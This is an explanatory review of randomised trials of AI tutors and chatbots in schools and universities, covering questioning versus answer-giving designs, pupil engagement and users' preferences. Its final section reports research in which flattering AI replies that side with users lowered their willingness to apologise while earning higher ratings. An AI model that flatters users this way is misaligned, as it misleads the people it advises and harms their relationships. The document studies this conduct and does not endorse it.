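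Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, had 194 people research a debated topic, such as whether schools should require uniforms, with either a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini or a search engine. Before and after the research, people listed arguments on both sides and explained their own position. The researchers counted the new arguments and gave each final explanation up to two points for coherence and up to two for the perspectives it mentioned.

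| | Chatbot | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments listed afterwards | 2.77 | 2.58 |
| Reasoning score (out of 4) | 2.82 | 2.85 |
| Time spent researching (seconds) | 479 | 329 |

Neither the number of arguments nor the reasoning score differed significantly, even though the chatbot users spent almost 50% longer on their research, perhaps because they had longer answers to read. However, participants wrote their explanations straight away, so the experiment could have missed a difference in what they remembered weeks later. The topics were also familiar, so many people may have already known the main arguments.

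People who started with strong opinions listed fewer new arguments and reasoned less well, whichever tool they used. Among chatbot users, those who rated themselves as more intellectually humble also did worse on both measures. This comparison was unplanned and the result may be due to chance, but it is a reason to be cautious about Mahjabin and Baten's dialogue, which raised people's ratings of their own humility without testing their arguments.

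Yu and colleagues did not vary how balanced the information was, and both tools generally covered their topics well. Researchers could still use the writing task to test the effect of balance. One group would use a chatbot that gives arguments for both sides, and another would use one that gives the same number of arguments for one side. Everyone would then write about a new topic without help, which would show whether people who had read both sides had learned to look for the other side themselves.

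## Trials in schools

In most experiments so far, people spent an hour or two with an assistant and had little to do except use it, whereas school pupils may have one for months and can easily ignore it. Researchers have tested questioning assistants in mathematics lessons in four trials. The results ranged from no gain over textbook practice to a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Only one trial compared a chatbot that withheld answers with one that gave them. The other three mostly tested combinations of software, teaching and AI.

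### Hints or answers from the same model

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested two chatbots with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute sessions that together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam question closely resembled a practice problem, so the exam measured near transfer a few minutes after practice.

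Only the practice period differed between groups. Some classes had just their textbook and notes, while others also had laptops with one of two GPT-4 chatbots. The unrestricted chatbot was instructed to tutor students but also to do as they asked, so it usually gave them the solution on request. The hint-giving chatbot was instructed never to reveal the full solution, to ask what the student had tried before helping, and to give as little information as possible at first.

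Teachers also supplied the hint-giving chatbot with the correct solution to each problem and notes on common errors. In one problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. The chatbot had the answer (2*x* − 3*y* + 13 = 0) and the steps to reach it, along with instructions to begin by asking what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines and to correct anyone who thought the slope was 2 instead of 2/3.

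The table adds each chatbot's estimated effect to the average score of the group without AI.

| How students practised | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Hint-giving chatbot | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.2 SD. The hint-giving chatbot more than doubled practice scores, but its students' exam scores did not differ detectably from those of students who had practised from a textbook. The trial was large enough that its data make an exam gain of more than about 2 points (0.08 SD) unlikely. An advantage as large as that of Asher and colleagues' fence tutor would have been nearly 7 points.

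Students misjudged how both chatbots affected them. Those with the unrestricted version did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those with the hint-giving version thought they had done better.

### Copied answers and wrong answers

The two chatbots ran on the same model and looked the same to students, so this trial comes closest to isolating the effect of withholding answers. But the hint-giving chatbot also had the correct solutions, which was a big advantage because GPT-4 often got these problems wrong. When Bastani and colleagues asked the unrestricted chatbot for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time.

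The researchers then checked whether results differed between problems that GPT-4 usually got right and those it usually got wrong. Their estimates imply that, on problems it always got right, the unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 36 points and the hint-giving one by 34. The hint-giving chatbot's large lead during practice therefore seems to have come from the correct solutions it had been given.

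Bastani and colleagues concluded that the unrestricted chatbot harmed exam performance because students mostly copied its answers. If students had been studying its solutions, faulty reasoning in a solution should have hurt them on the matching exam question, but the researchers found no evidence that it did. The message records fit this explanation. Students with the unrestricted chatbot most often just asked for the answer. Those with the hint-giving chatbot sent more messages, spent 13% more time with it, and increasingly asked for help or tried an answer of their own over the four sessions.

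Current models would rarely get such problems wrong, so an unrestricted chatbot today would probably raise practice scores as much as a hint-giving one. Its effect on exam scores is less clear. For problems that GPT-4 always got right, the unrestricted chatbot changed exam scores by an estimated −3.5 points and the hint-giving one by +2.9 points, but neither estimate is reliably different from zero.

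The trial also can't separate the effect of the hint-giving chatbot's questions from the effects of the other things it did. It made students show their work first, told them whether an answer was right, and explained their mistakes. Sessions were the same length, so extra study time does not explain the results. Most of the researchers worked at the University of Pennsylvania, whose Wharton School funded the trial. One researcher, a mathematics teacher, had headed the Turkish school's mathematics department, but independent graders marked the students' work.

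### A tutor that pupils seldom asked

Students in the Turkish trial had laptops that could open only the chatbot. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied a more ordinary situation, in which an AI tutor is available alongside the exercises and pupils decide whether to use it. Their trial ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee.

The pupils were behind in mathematics and already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a platform with online lessons and exercises. Pupils in these grades could chat with the platform's AI tutor, Khanmigo, which asked guiding questions instead of giving answers. The other grades continued their usual remedial teaching, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other mathematics software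 without an AI tutor.

Pupils in the Khan Academy grades gained about 0.06 SD more per school year than the others. The estimate was 0.02 SD for the first year and 0.08 SD for the second, when pupils practised more, though the difference between the years could be due to chance. These intention-to-treat estimates include pupils who caught up and left the remedial sessions.

The gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without AI. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that each hour of practice raised scores by 0.0072 SD. An earlier study of the platform without Khanmigo estimated 0.0047 SD on average, and 0.0086 SD in classrooms that made the best use of their time. That study also found smaller gains per hour for weaker pupils, so Khanmigo may have added to the gains in Tennessee, but close supervision could explain the difference just as well.

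Khanmigo could not have added much, because pupils seldom used it. In the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 pupils to the exercises they were working on. Although 96% of these pupils messaged Khanmigo at least once, the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. When pupils wrote after a mistake, they typically sent three messages.

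| What pupils sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A short answer to one of its questions, without explanation | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Little effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something off the subject | 9.3% |

One pupil asked for an essay on the history of pizza. Another wanted the answer because they had already got the question wrong and saw no point in doing it again.

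The 14.5% figure probably understates how much thinking pupils did because, as Oreopoulos and Low point out, a Socratic tutor's questions invite short answers. Even a correct final equation in the fence experiment would probably count as an unexplained answer under this classification. The 17% figure is stronger evidence of low engagement, since a pupil who sends nothing after a mistake gets no tutoring.

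This trial does not isolate the effect of questioning or of access to AI, because no group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, and the grades with Khan Academy also got exercises matched to their test scores. Both groups attended 94% of their remedial sessions, so extra time in class does not explain the effect. Among the pupils with Khan Academy, those who mastered more skills per week scored higher at the end of term. Those who chatted more with Khanmigo did not, once the researchers took skills into account. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the exercises accounted for most of the effect.

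Oreopoulos is at the University of Toronto, and Low is at Charles River Associates, a consultancy. Research councils and foundations paid for the trial. Khan Academy supplied data and advice about its platform but did not design or run the study. The researchers had also named Tennessee's annual state test as a main outcome, but those results are still to come.

### Khan's figure and Khan Academy's redesign

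Sal Khan, who founded and runs Khan Academy, argues in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that the 0.06 and 0.08 figures understate the result and that readers should focus on 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of taking part for the whole second year.

Oreopoulos and Low calculated the 0.14 SD figure by dividing the second-year effect of 0.084 SD by the share of the year that pupils spent in the remedial program, about 60%. They deliberately avoided measuring the gain only among pupils who stayed all year, although Khan describes the figure that way. Pupils left when their scores improved, so comparing only those who stayed would have excluded many of the program's successes. The calculation assumes that pupils stop benefiting as soon as they leave, so 0.14 is too high if the benefits continue.

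A school that expects to keep pupils in such a program all year could reasonably use the 0.14 figure, while a district deciding whether to offer it should expect an effect closer to 0.08. Khan also points out that most of the comparison classes used rival software, so these figures don't measure the full benefit of using Khan Academy instead of no software. But they cover the whole platform, so even a larger estimate would not be evidence that Khanmigo's questions helped.

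Khan accepts that pupils rarely used the tutor. The education news site Chalkbeat reported that Khan had already called the tutor a "non-event" for most students. Khan Academy has since redesigned its classroom software so that Khanmigo starts automatically during practice, and all its partner districts are due to use the new version in the 2026–27 school year.

Opening the tutor automatically may not be enough to get pupils to use it more. In January 2026, during the trial, Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself soon after a page loaded, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils sent messages. The redesign goes further by building the tutor into the exercises, but the trial ended before these schools received it.

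Another experiment in the same district had more encouraging results. Oreopoulos and other colleagues built their own exercise program, in which a chatbot appeared automatically and pupils could not move on until they had answered correctly. Chalkbeat reports that pupils with the chatbot worked more slowly but more accurately. A week later, without AI, they were more likely to answer similar questions correctly, though Oreopoulos and Low call this effect small and imprecise.

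### A conversation after every mistake

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools that already used Eedi, an online mathematics platform. Over seven weeks, when pupils made a mistake on the first question of a unit, 91 of them received a prewritten hint and the other 74 were offered a text chat with a tutor. For each chat, the platform randomly chose either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, supervised by a human tutor.

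Google and Eedi instructed LearnLM to be brief and Socratic, and not to give the answer. Like the hint-giving chatbot in Turkey, it had the correct solution, along with the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misunderstanding behind it. The supervising tutors, all qualified teachers, read every draft before the pupil saw it. They sent 76.4% of the drafts unchanged or with only one or two characters changed, often to remove an emoji. Five of the 3,617 drafts contained factual errors.

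After the hint or chat, pupils tried the same question again. The best test of learning was the first question of the next unit, which covered a new topic that built on the previous one.

| Help after a mistake | Correct on the same question | Correct on the next unit's first question |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

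LearnLM and human tutors both beat hints by a large margin on the repeated question and by a much smaller one on the next topic. On the next topic, LearnLM outperformed human tutors by 5.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4. Google and Eedi estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better, so the result is promising but could still be due to chance. They counted only pupils who reached the next unit on the same day, so the figures don't measure what pupils remembered a week later.

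The supervising tutors edited or rewrote about a quarter of LearnLM's drafts, and 44.3% of those changes were to the pace of the conversation, usually to let a pupil move on. After one pupil chose the right answer, LearnLM drafted a question asking for an explanation in the pupil's own words. The tutor deleted the question and explained the step instead. All five tutors interviewed after the trial raised this problem. One said that pupils "just got frustrated" and lost all interest in the question, so the tutor overrode the model.

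LearnLM's result therefore depended on both the model's questions and a tutor's judgment about when to stop them. Pupils using the model without a tutor might have learned less or closed the chat. The tutors still liked its questions, and some said they had learned new ones from it. One tutor, who had previously tried to work out pupils' misunderstandings alone, learned from LearnLM to ask pupils why they had chosen an answer. If tutors began asking such questions in their own chats, the trial would understate the difference between LearnLM and human tutoring.

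The comparison with human tutors does not isolate the effect of questioning, because the human tutors were free to ask questions too. The comparison with hints does not isolate it either, because tutoring also gave pupils a live conversation and a teacher's attention. The comparison with hints may also favour tutoring, because the researchers counted pupils who cancelled a chat before it began among those who received hints. If the least interested pupils cancelled most often, hints would look less effective than they are. Google developed LearnLM and Eedi owns the platform, so both had an interest in a good result.

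### AI as half of the week's lessons

In a Google trial in Sierra Leone, teachers planned whole lessons around the AI. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports on the trial, which ran for nine weeks in late 2025 with 1,763 pupils in 48 seventh- and eighth-grade classes. Half of the classes had ordinary mathematics lessons. The other half used Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons. Guided Learning is a setting in Google's Gemini app that leads users through a problem step by step.

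In a Guided Learning lesson, the teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked in pairs with Gemini, the class discussed what they had learned, and the teacher summed up. Teachers wrote the first prompt for pupils to type and put further questions on the board. In each pair, one pupil typed while the other took notes and helped think through the questions, and they swapped roles the next lesson.

By the end, the Guided Learning classes scored 0.258 SD higher than the others, after adjustment for starting scores. That would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google and Fab AI equate this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress at the pace typical of poorer countries, a figure that is large mostly because pupils there usually progress slowly. The 95% interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488 SD, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Without the adjustment,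 the estimate was 0.216 SD and not statistically significant. The adjustment is reasonable because the Guided Learning classes happened to start about 0.17 SD behind.

Pupils used the tutor far more than pupils in Tennessee did. According to attendance records, 69% spent at least the planned 12 hours in Guided Learning lessons. Attendance doesn't show that a pupil engaged with Gemini, but the conversations suggest that most did. A language model classified 76.4% of Gemini's messages as questions that helped pupils towards the answer, and only 2.1% as direct solutions. Conversations in which pupils mainly wanted a solution fell from 25% of messages in the first week to 1% by the last week of November. It probably helped that a teacher walked round the room and a classmate shared the screen.

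The Tennessee and Sierra Leone trials differed in too many ways for the larger effect to show that Gemini teaches better than Khanmigo. The Tennessee pupils were all behind in mathematics, and most of their comparison classes already used educational software. Besides the software, the Sierra Leone trial added pair work, class discussion and carefully planned lessons, any of which might help without AI. No group in that trial had the same lessons with worksheets instead of Gemini, or with an AI that gave answers.

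Differences in teacher training cannot explain the gain, because every teacher took the same one-day training before the researchers drew lots. Extra scheduled teaching cannot explain it either, because the Guided Learning classes used Gemini in place of ordinary lessons. One teacher of a comparison class reported running additional lessons to help those pupils keep up, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

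Google led the research on its own product, with support from the Gates Foundation and Google's charity, Google.org. Fab AI, which works on educational technology, led the evaluation. Oxford MeasurEd wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 SD for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average, and about 0.06 SD for one who started one standard deviation below. Kirschner and colleagues' argument about working memory would predict this if the weaker pupils could not answer Gemini's questions. Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation, reading and familiarity with computers also matter, and teachers reported that many pupils struggled to read the screen. However, pupils' initial reading scores made no detectable difference to how much they gained.

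The results also differed by grade. Eighth-graders gained about 0.35 SD, while seventh-graders with Guided Learning did 0.08 SD worse than those in ordinary lessons. The seventh-grade figure is statistically significant, but it comes from only 16 classes, and standard statistical methods tend to overstate precision with so few classes. The average gain of 0.258 SD therefore came from the eighth-graders, and the trial provides no evidence that the same lessons would help seventh-graders.

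## Trials with university students

In the school trials, pupils used AI tutors in lessons with a teacher in the room. University students do much of their studying alone, can ignore a tutor their university provides, and usually have access to another chatbot. The two largest university trials had conflicting results. At the University of Maryland, students got lower grades in courses with an AI tutor, while across 19 universities, students did better on exams when their instructors had designed AI tools for the course. Neither these trials nor smaller ones at other universities isolate the effect of questioning, and the Maryland tutor's questioning mode was rarely on.

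### Study mode against a web search

OpenAI tested study mode, ChatGPT's tutoring setting, on more than 300 university students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. According to OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), one group studied with online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. Two other groups used versions of study mode that guided students slightly differently. The sessions were meant to last 40 minutes.

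In microeconomics, students who had access to study mode scored about 15% higher in relative terms than those without AI (for example, about 69 marks out of 100 rather than 60). Both versions of study mode had a similar effect. In neuroscience, the study mode groups did a little better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. These are intention-to-treat effects, so they include students who hardly used study mode.

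Questioning may suit neuroscience less well because the subject, like the nuclear safety procedures in the MIT experiment, involves many facts. A simpler possible explanation is that, as OpenAI reports, technical and onboarding problems affected how long students studied neuroscience with study mode.

The larger problem is that no group used ordinary ChatGPT. Students could ask study mode to explain anything they didn't follow, but an ordinary chatbot would have done that too. Comparing the two versions of study mode doesn't solve this, because both guided students. Adding an ordinary ChatGPT group could change the conclusion. In Bastani and colleagues' Turkish trial, the hint-giving chatbot led to better exam scores than the unrestricted one, but no better than a textbook. Study mode could show the opposite pattern, with better results than a web search but no better than an ordinary chatbot.

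OpenAI published these results in March 2026, before it had finished analysing its data. It acknowledges that the important question is whether the gains last. It is now studying nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review, describes an experiment with ordinary ChatGPT at the University of Nottingham. Franco and colleagues gave 572 students a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto, then about 20 minutes of practice questions. One group could only browse, another had unrestricted ChatGPT, and a third had ChatGPT with brief written advice on using it to learn. On a test without AI, neither ChatGPT group differed detectably from the browsing group (0.04 SD for unrestricted access, −0.12 SD for access with advice). Students with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions.

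The advice was for the students and did not change how ChatGPT replied, so this trial did not test an assistant that asks questions. But it gives some reason to doubt that students will turn an ordinary chatbot into a good tutor just because someone tells them how.

### A physics tutor at Harvard

Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, compared an AI tutor with a live active-learning class, in which students spend much of the time working on problems instead of listening. Such a class is a much stronger alternative than a web search. According to *A Harvard AI tutor beat the live class* (2026), a summary of the trial, the participants were 194 physics undergraduates, who studied surface tension and fluid flow in two consecutive weeks of autumn 2023. Each student had one lesson with the tutor and the other in class, so differences in ability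 between students matter less. Students learned more with the tutor, and in less time.

Both the tutor and the active-learning class gave students problems to work on. The tutor was instructed to reveal one step at a time and to encourage students who immediately wanted the answer to try first. Otherwise, it mostly answered students' questions and asked few of its own. The tutor's advantage may therefore have come from other features, such as letting students work at their own pace and get help as soon as they were stuck.

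Students also had little chance to ignore the tutor, because the researchers scheduled the home sessions and supervised them over Zoom, according to the public broadcaster KQED. Kestin has since tried the tutor as a homework assistant and sees promising signs on basic problems but not on advanced ones.

Another tutor, Macro Buddy, is a customised version of ChatGPT designed more explicitly to guide students' reasoning. The economists Babaei-Balderlou and Shakya tried it in a macroeconomics course at the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse with 140 students in four sections. They report in *We designed an AI tutor that helps college students reason* that students who used Macro Buddy and also discussed the work with classmates earned higher exam scores than students who worked alone without it. The discussion could account for some or all of that difference, since it exposed students to other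 ways of reasoning. With only four sections, one unusually strong group could also have a large effect on the result.

### Two large trials with opposite results

The Maryland trial tested the university's Virtual Study Assistant, a chatbot based on GPT-4o that answers questions using course materials chosen by the instructor. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would add the chatbot. Fifteen of the 30 instructors added it, according to Barshay (2026) in *Same researcher, opposite results*. The chatbot answered directly by default, but instructors could switch it to a tutoring mode that guided students towards the answer.

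Among sections of the same course, access to the chatbot lowered final grades by 0.37 SD, which would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 36th percentile. Recorded participation in online activities, such as discussions, quizzes and assignments, fell by 0.90 SD. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university. Homework scores did not rise, although students could use the chatbot while doing homework.

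The estimate for all the courses is less certain. A later version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, puts it at 0.29 SD and gives the p-value only as below 0.10.

In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), each instructor decided what AI tool to build. Instructors who wanted to take part submitted a plan for using AI in their course, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would start straight away and which would wait a term. They helped instructors build their tools and held regular meetings where instructors compared ideas.

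| | Maryland | 19 universities |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 2,379 | 7,200, of whom 4,768 were in the exam analysis |
| Instructors | 30 | 42 |
| Subjects | Sciences, social sciences, humanities and education | Applied science, technology, engineering and mathematics |
| AI | One chatbot, which instructors could adjust | Tools that each instructor designed |
| Measure of learning | Final course grade | Supervised exams without AI |
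| Effect on that measure | −0.37 SD (same course), −0.29 SD (all courses) | +0.32 SD |
| Effect on participation | −0.90 SD (same course) | −0.07 SD, not significant |

The second trial also compared each class's scores with those from earlier terms. Suppose a class averaged 70 points in earlier terms and 76 in the term when its instructor introduced AI, while a class whose instructor had not yet introduced it went from 72 to 74. The estimated effect is (76 − 70) − (74 − 72) = 4 points. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, removes lasting differences between instructors, such as how generously they mark, and changes that affect every class, such as students using more AI of their own.

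Li and colleagues estimated the effect in two ways. The estimate from individual scores is 0.32 SD (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59). However, students in the AI classes could refuse to share their individual data, and on average about a fifth did. If weaker students refused more often, the AI classes would look better than they were. The estimate from class averages is slightly lower, at 0.26 SD (0.02 to 0.51), but is probably safer because it includes everyone.

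There are reasons to doubt both figures. The researchers left out ten sets of class results because students could have used AI in the exam. This exclusion makes sense for a measure of unassisted performance, but they had not planned it before the trial. Instructors also knew when their class had the AI they had designed, and many are co-authors of the paper, so they may have put more effort into teaching that term. However, they had to choose their measure of learning before they knew which group they were in, which made it harder to pick a flattering one.

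### Lower grades without using the tutor

Bartanen (2026), an education professor, argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that many of the Maryland paper's main claims are unsupported or wrong. Bartanen praises the trial's ambition but points out that only about 15% of the students with access to the chatbot ever used it. About 40% of those users had a single session, and most of the use came from one or two science and mathematics courses.

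Such low use makes the estimated effects hard to believe, as a calculation shows. If the chatbot affected only the people who used it, the drop in grades among users would have to be

0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD

A fall that large would move a student from the middle of the group to the bottom 1%. The same calculation for participation gives 6 SD. Use may have been higher in the courses that produced these estimates. But even if half of the students had used the chatbot, their grades would have had to fall by 0.74 SD, in most cases after only one or two sessions.

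The University of Maryland's summary, *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, reports that the findings held even for students who had access to the chatbot but did not use it. Conversations with the chatbot therefore can't explain most of the result. Either offering the chatbot changed something else about the courses, or the two sets of courses differed for some other reason.

The offer could have lowered grades indirectly. Instructors may have set fewer online activities because they expected the chatbot to help students. Students may have taken an official chatbot as a sign that AI was welcome and used ChatGPT more. Palmer (2026) notes in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that they had other AI tools available. But it would be surprising if these effects lowered grades this much in classes where most students never opened the chatbot.

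Differences between instructors are at least as plausible an explanation. A few strict markers in one group could lower its average grade, and a few instructors who set no online quizzes could lower its recorded participation. Random assignment evens out such differences when there are hundreds of instructors, but it often fails to with 30. The trial averaged 79 students per instructor. If a fifth of the variation in grades were due to differences between instructors, the usual correction for cluster assignment would mean that the 2,379 students provided about as much information as 143 students assigned individually. Comparing sections of the same course removes some of the variation between instructors but leaves fewer instructors to compare.

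Bartanen thinks readers could reasonably dismiss the findings on this basis, which seems right for the claim that using the tutor harmed students. The trial is still evidence that students may ignore a chatbot placed beside their course materials, much as pupils in Tennessee seldom wrote to Khanmigo. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the paper, told Palmer that "we don't have clear findings from the study". The university has held off on making the chatbot more widely available.

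The result provides even less evidence about the effects of questioning. Only two instructors still had the tutoring mode switched on at the end of term, and the researchers say their findings do not establish the effects of tutoring with more guidance. Liu and colleagues also classified 73.8% of students' requests as seeking information, explanations or solutions, 11.3% as practice or test preparation, and 0.7% as asking for feedback on the student's own work.

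### Why the two results might differ

The two estimates differ by 0.26 + 0.29 = 0.55 SD, and part of that gap could be chance because both are imprecise. The class-level estimate from the 19 universities has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 0.12 SD. The standard error of the estimate for all Maryland courses was about 0.15 to 0.18 SD if its p-value was between 0.05 and 0.10. The gap therefore has a standard error of about √(0.12² + 0.16²) = 0.20 SD, and chance alone would produce a 0.55 SD gap less than 1% of the time. However, standard errors based on so few instructors may be too small. The trials also measured different things. A course grade can include homework, participation and an instructor's judgement, so it doesn't measure only unassisted performance.

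Li and colleagues, who include Hamsa Bastani, the leader of the Turkish trial, think their result was positive because instructors designed the AI for their own classes, whereas earlier trials gave everyone a standard tool. An instructor who has built a tool knows what students find difficult and has a reason to get them to use it. But no group in Li's trial received a standard chatbot, so the trial can't show that the same tools would have failed if someone else had designed them. The instructors were also willing to add AI, and it's unclear whether those with less interest in it would get similar results.

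Another possible reason is that most instructors in the 19-university trial made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before the AI answered, while the Maryland chatbot usually answered straight away. This fits Asher and colleagues' argument for making people try first, but the trials differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence for it.

A more direct experiment suggests that simply delaying access to AI doesn't help. Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study an economics text for a test. One group had only the text, a second could also use an AI tutor throughout, and a third could use the tutor only after reading on their own. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD on average, but students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to read first. If the two AI groups were the same size, these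 results imply gains of about 0.33 SD with unrestricted access and 0.12 SD with delayed access.

Reading is less demanding than attempting a problem, so these results don't contradict Asher and colleagues. But the results suggest that developers can't expect to improve learning just by making students wait for the AI. In a session this short, waiting also leaves them less time to use it.

The Maryland researchers suggest that their tutor may also have replaced other coursework, and some students who used it reported asking their instructors fewer questions. But this could only affect students who used the tutor, so it can't explain lower participation among those who never opened it. In the 19-university trial, participation did not change detectably, and many of the tools gave students more to do. In one class, students took a short quiz before each lesson, where they had to explain their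 answers and then respond to follow-up questions. Others had practice exams, or simulated clients who challenged students' decisions.

Extra practice may explain much of the gain. When Li and colleagues asked students what they liked about the AI, 49.2% of the 1,414 who gave informative answers mentioned practice or exam preparation, while only 2.0% mentioned support for critical thinking, such as getting hints instead of answers. A large supply of practice problems is an obvious way to raise exam scores, and a tutor that isn't Socratic could also provide it. However, what students liked isn't necessarily what taught them most.

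Socratic coaching was still common in the trial, with some form of it in 19 of the 30 classes whose tools the researchers categorised. One such tool helped students find errors in code and explained the logic without writing graded code for them. But the average class used AI for three purposes, so most of these classes also had other tools, such as guides to the course materials or tutors for exam practice. The coaches also didn't always work as intended. One instructor rewrote the instructions several times, but the AI "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions".

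Comparing the 19 classes that had Socratic coaching with the 11 that did not would not show whether the coaching made a difference. Li and colleagues say their trial is too small to distinguish between kinds of AI. A rough calculation from the precision of their overall estimate suggests that two groups of this size would have to differ by about 0.5 SD for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Instructors also chose their own tools, so even a difference that large might reflect which instructors chose coaching or which subjects they taught. A better test would randomly assign students within each course to a coach that asks questions or one that explains, and give both groups the same practice problems.

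## What users prefer and how they use these assistants

Users' reactions matter because a questioning assistant can only help people who keep using it, and because developers train their models partly on what users like. People seem to mind hearing both sides of an issue less than one might expect, but their reactions to being questioned vary more. They also often give high ratings to assistants that do them little good.

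### The feeling of learning

In 2019, the Harvard physicist Louis Deslauriers and colleagues tested whether students can tell how much they have learned. They randomly assigned physics students to a polished lecture or to a class where students tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor explained them. The students then swapped formats for a second topic. They scored higher on tests after the group work but felt they had learned more from the lecture.

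Deslauriers and colleagues argued that effort can feel like a lack of progress, while a fluent explanation makes the material seem easy. They advised teachers to warn students about this early in a course.

If an AI's questions have the same effect, students will tend to prefer answers even when questions teach them more. But reactions to AI tutors have been mixed. Adults in Asher and colleagues' experiment found the fence tutor less frustrating than written explanations, while more of the pupils in Blasco and Charisi's experiment found the Socratic chatbot unhelpful.

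### Preferring one chatbot and crediting the other

Chen and colleagues found a mismatch between preference and perceived learning among 41 university instructors and teaching assistants. Each participant discussed a problem from their own teaching with two chatbots, for up to ten minutes each. One chatbot asked about the problem and its causes before discussing possible solutions, while the other gave long lists of suggestions and examples. Half of the participants used the questioning chatbot first.

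| | Questioning chatbot | Answer-giving chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Typical number of messages from the instructor | 10 | 4 |
| Typical number of words from the instructor | 160 | 106 |
| Typical number of words from the chatbot | 431 | 1,765 |
| Instructors who preferred it | 13 | 21 |
| Instructors who credited it with something they had learned | 18 | 13 |

Only 39% of the instructors gave matching answers about which chatbot they preferred and which had taught them something. Given the totals for each answer, about a third would have matched by chance. Knowing an instructor's preference would therefore do little to help predict which chatbot they thought had taught them more.

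It is less clear that either chatbot did better. With so few people, chance could easily explain both the 21–13 split on preference and the 18–13 split on learning. The measure of learning was also weak, because the researchers asked what the instructors would use in their next class and where they had learned it, but did not check whether they used it or whether it worked.

The interviews suggest why people might like one chatbot but learn from the other. Some instructors valued questions that made them reflect on their teaching, but one said of the questioning chatbot, "I just want it to give me the solution." Some people also found the long lists overwhelming and did not know where to start. One experienced instructor wanted something in between.

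Instructors who were cautious about AI clearly preferred the answer-giving chatbot's practical guidance, while optimists tended to rate the questioning chatbot higher for encouraging reflection. Chen and colleagues also conclude that less experienced instructors favoured the questioning chatbot, but the ratings show only that these instructors were less likely to prefer the answer-giving chatbot's practical guidance. Among instructors with at least three years' experience, 75% rated the answer-giving chatbot higher for practical guidance. Of those with less experience, 42% rated it higher and 24% rated the questioning chatbot higher. Experience made no clear difference to the other ratings.

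### Advice that takes the user's side

People also tend to like an adviser that agrees with them. Cheng and colleagues studied this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute taken from Reddit, where users had judged the person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users.

In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own life with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

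The table shows how the flattering reply or chatbot changed people's answers, compared with the critical one, on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
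| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repairing the relationship included apologising, trying to make things better and changing one's own behaviour. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of people who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. The flattering replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which may help explain the difference.

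A developer who trained a model on these ratings would therefore reward replies that made people less willing to apologise. Users might not notice, since people were equally likely to call the flattering and critical AIs objective, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*.

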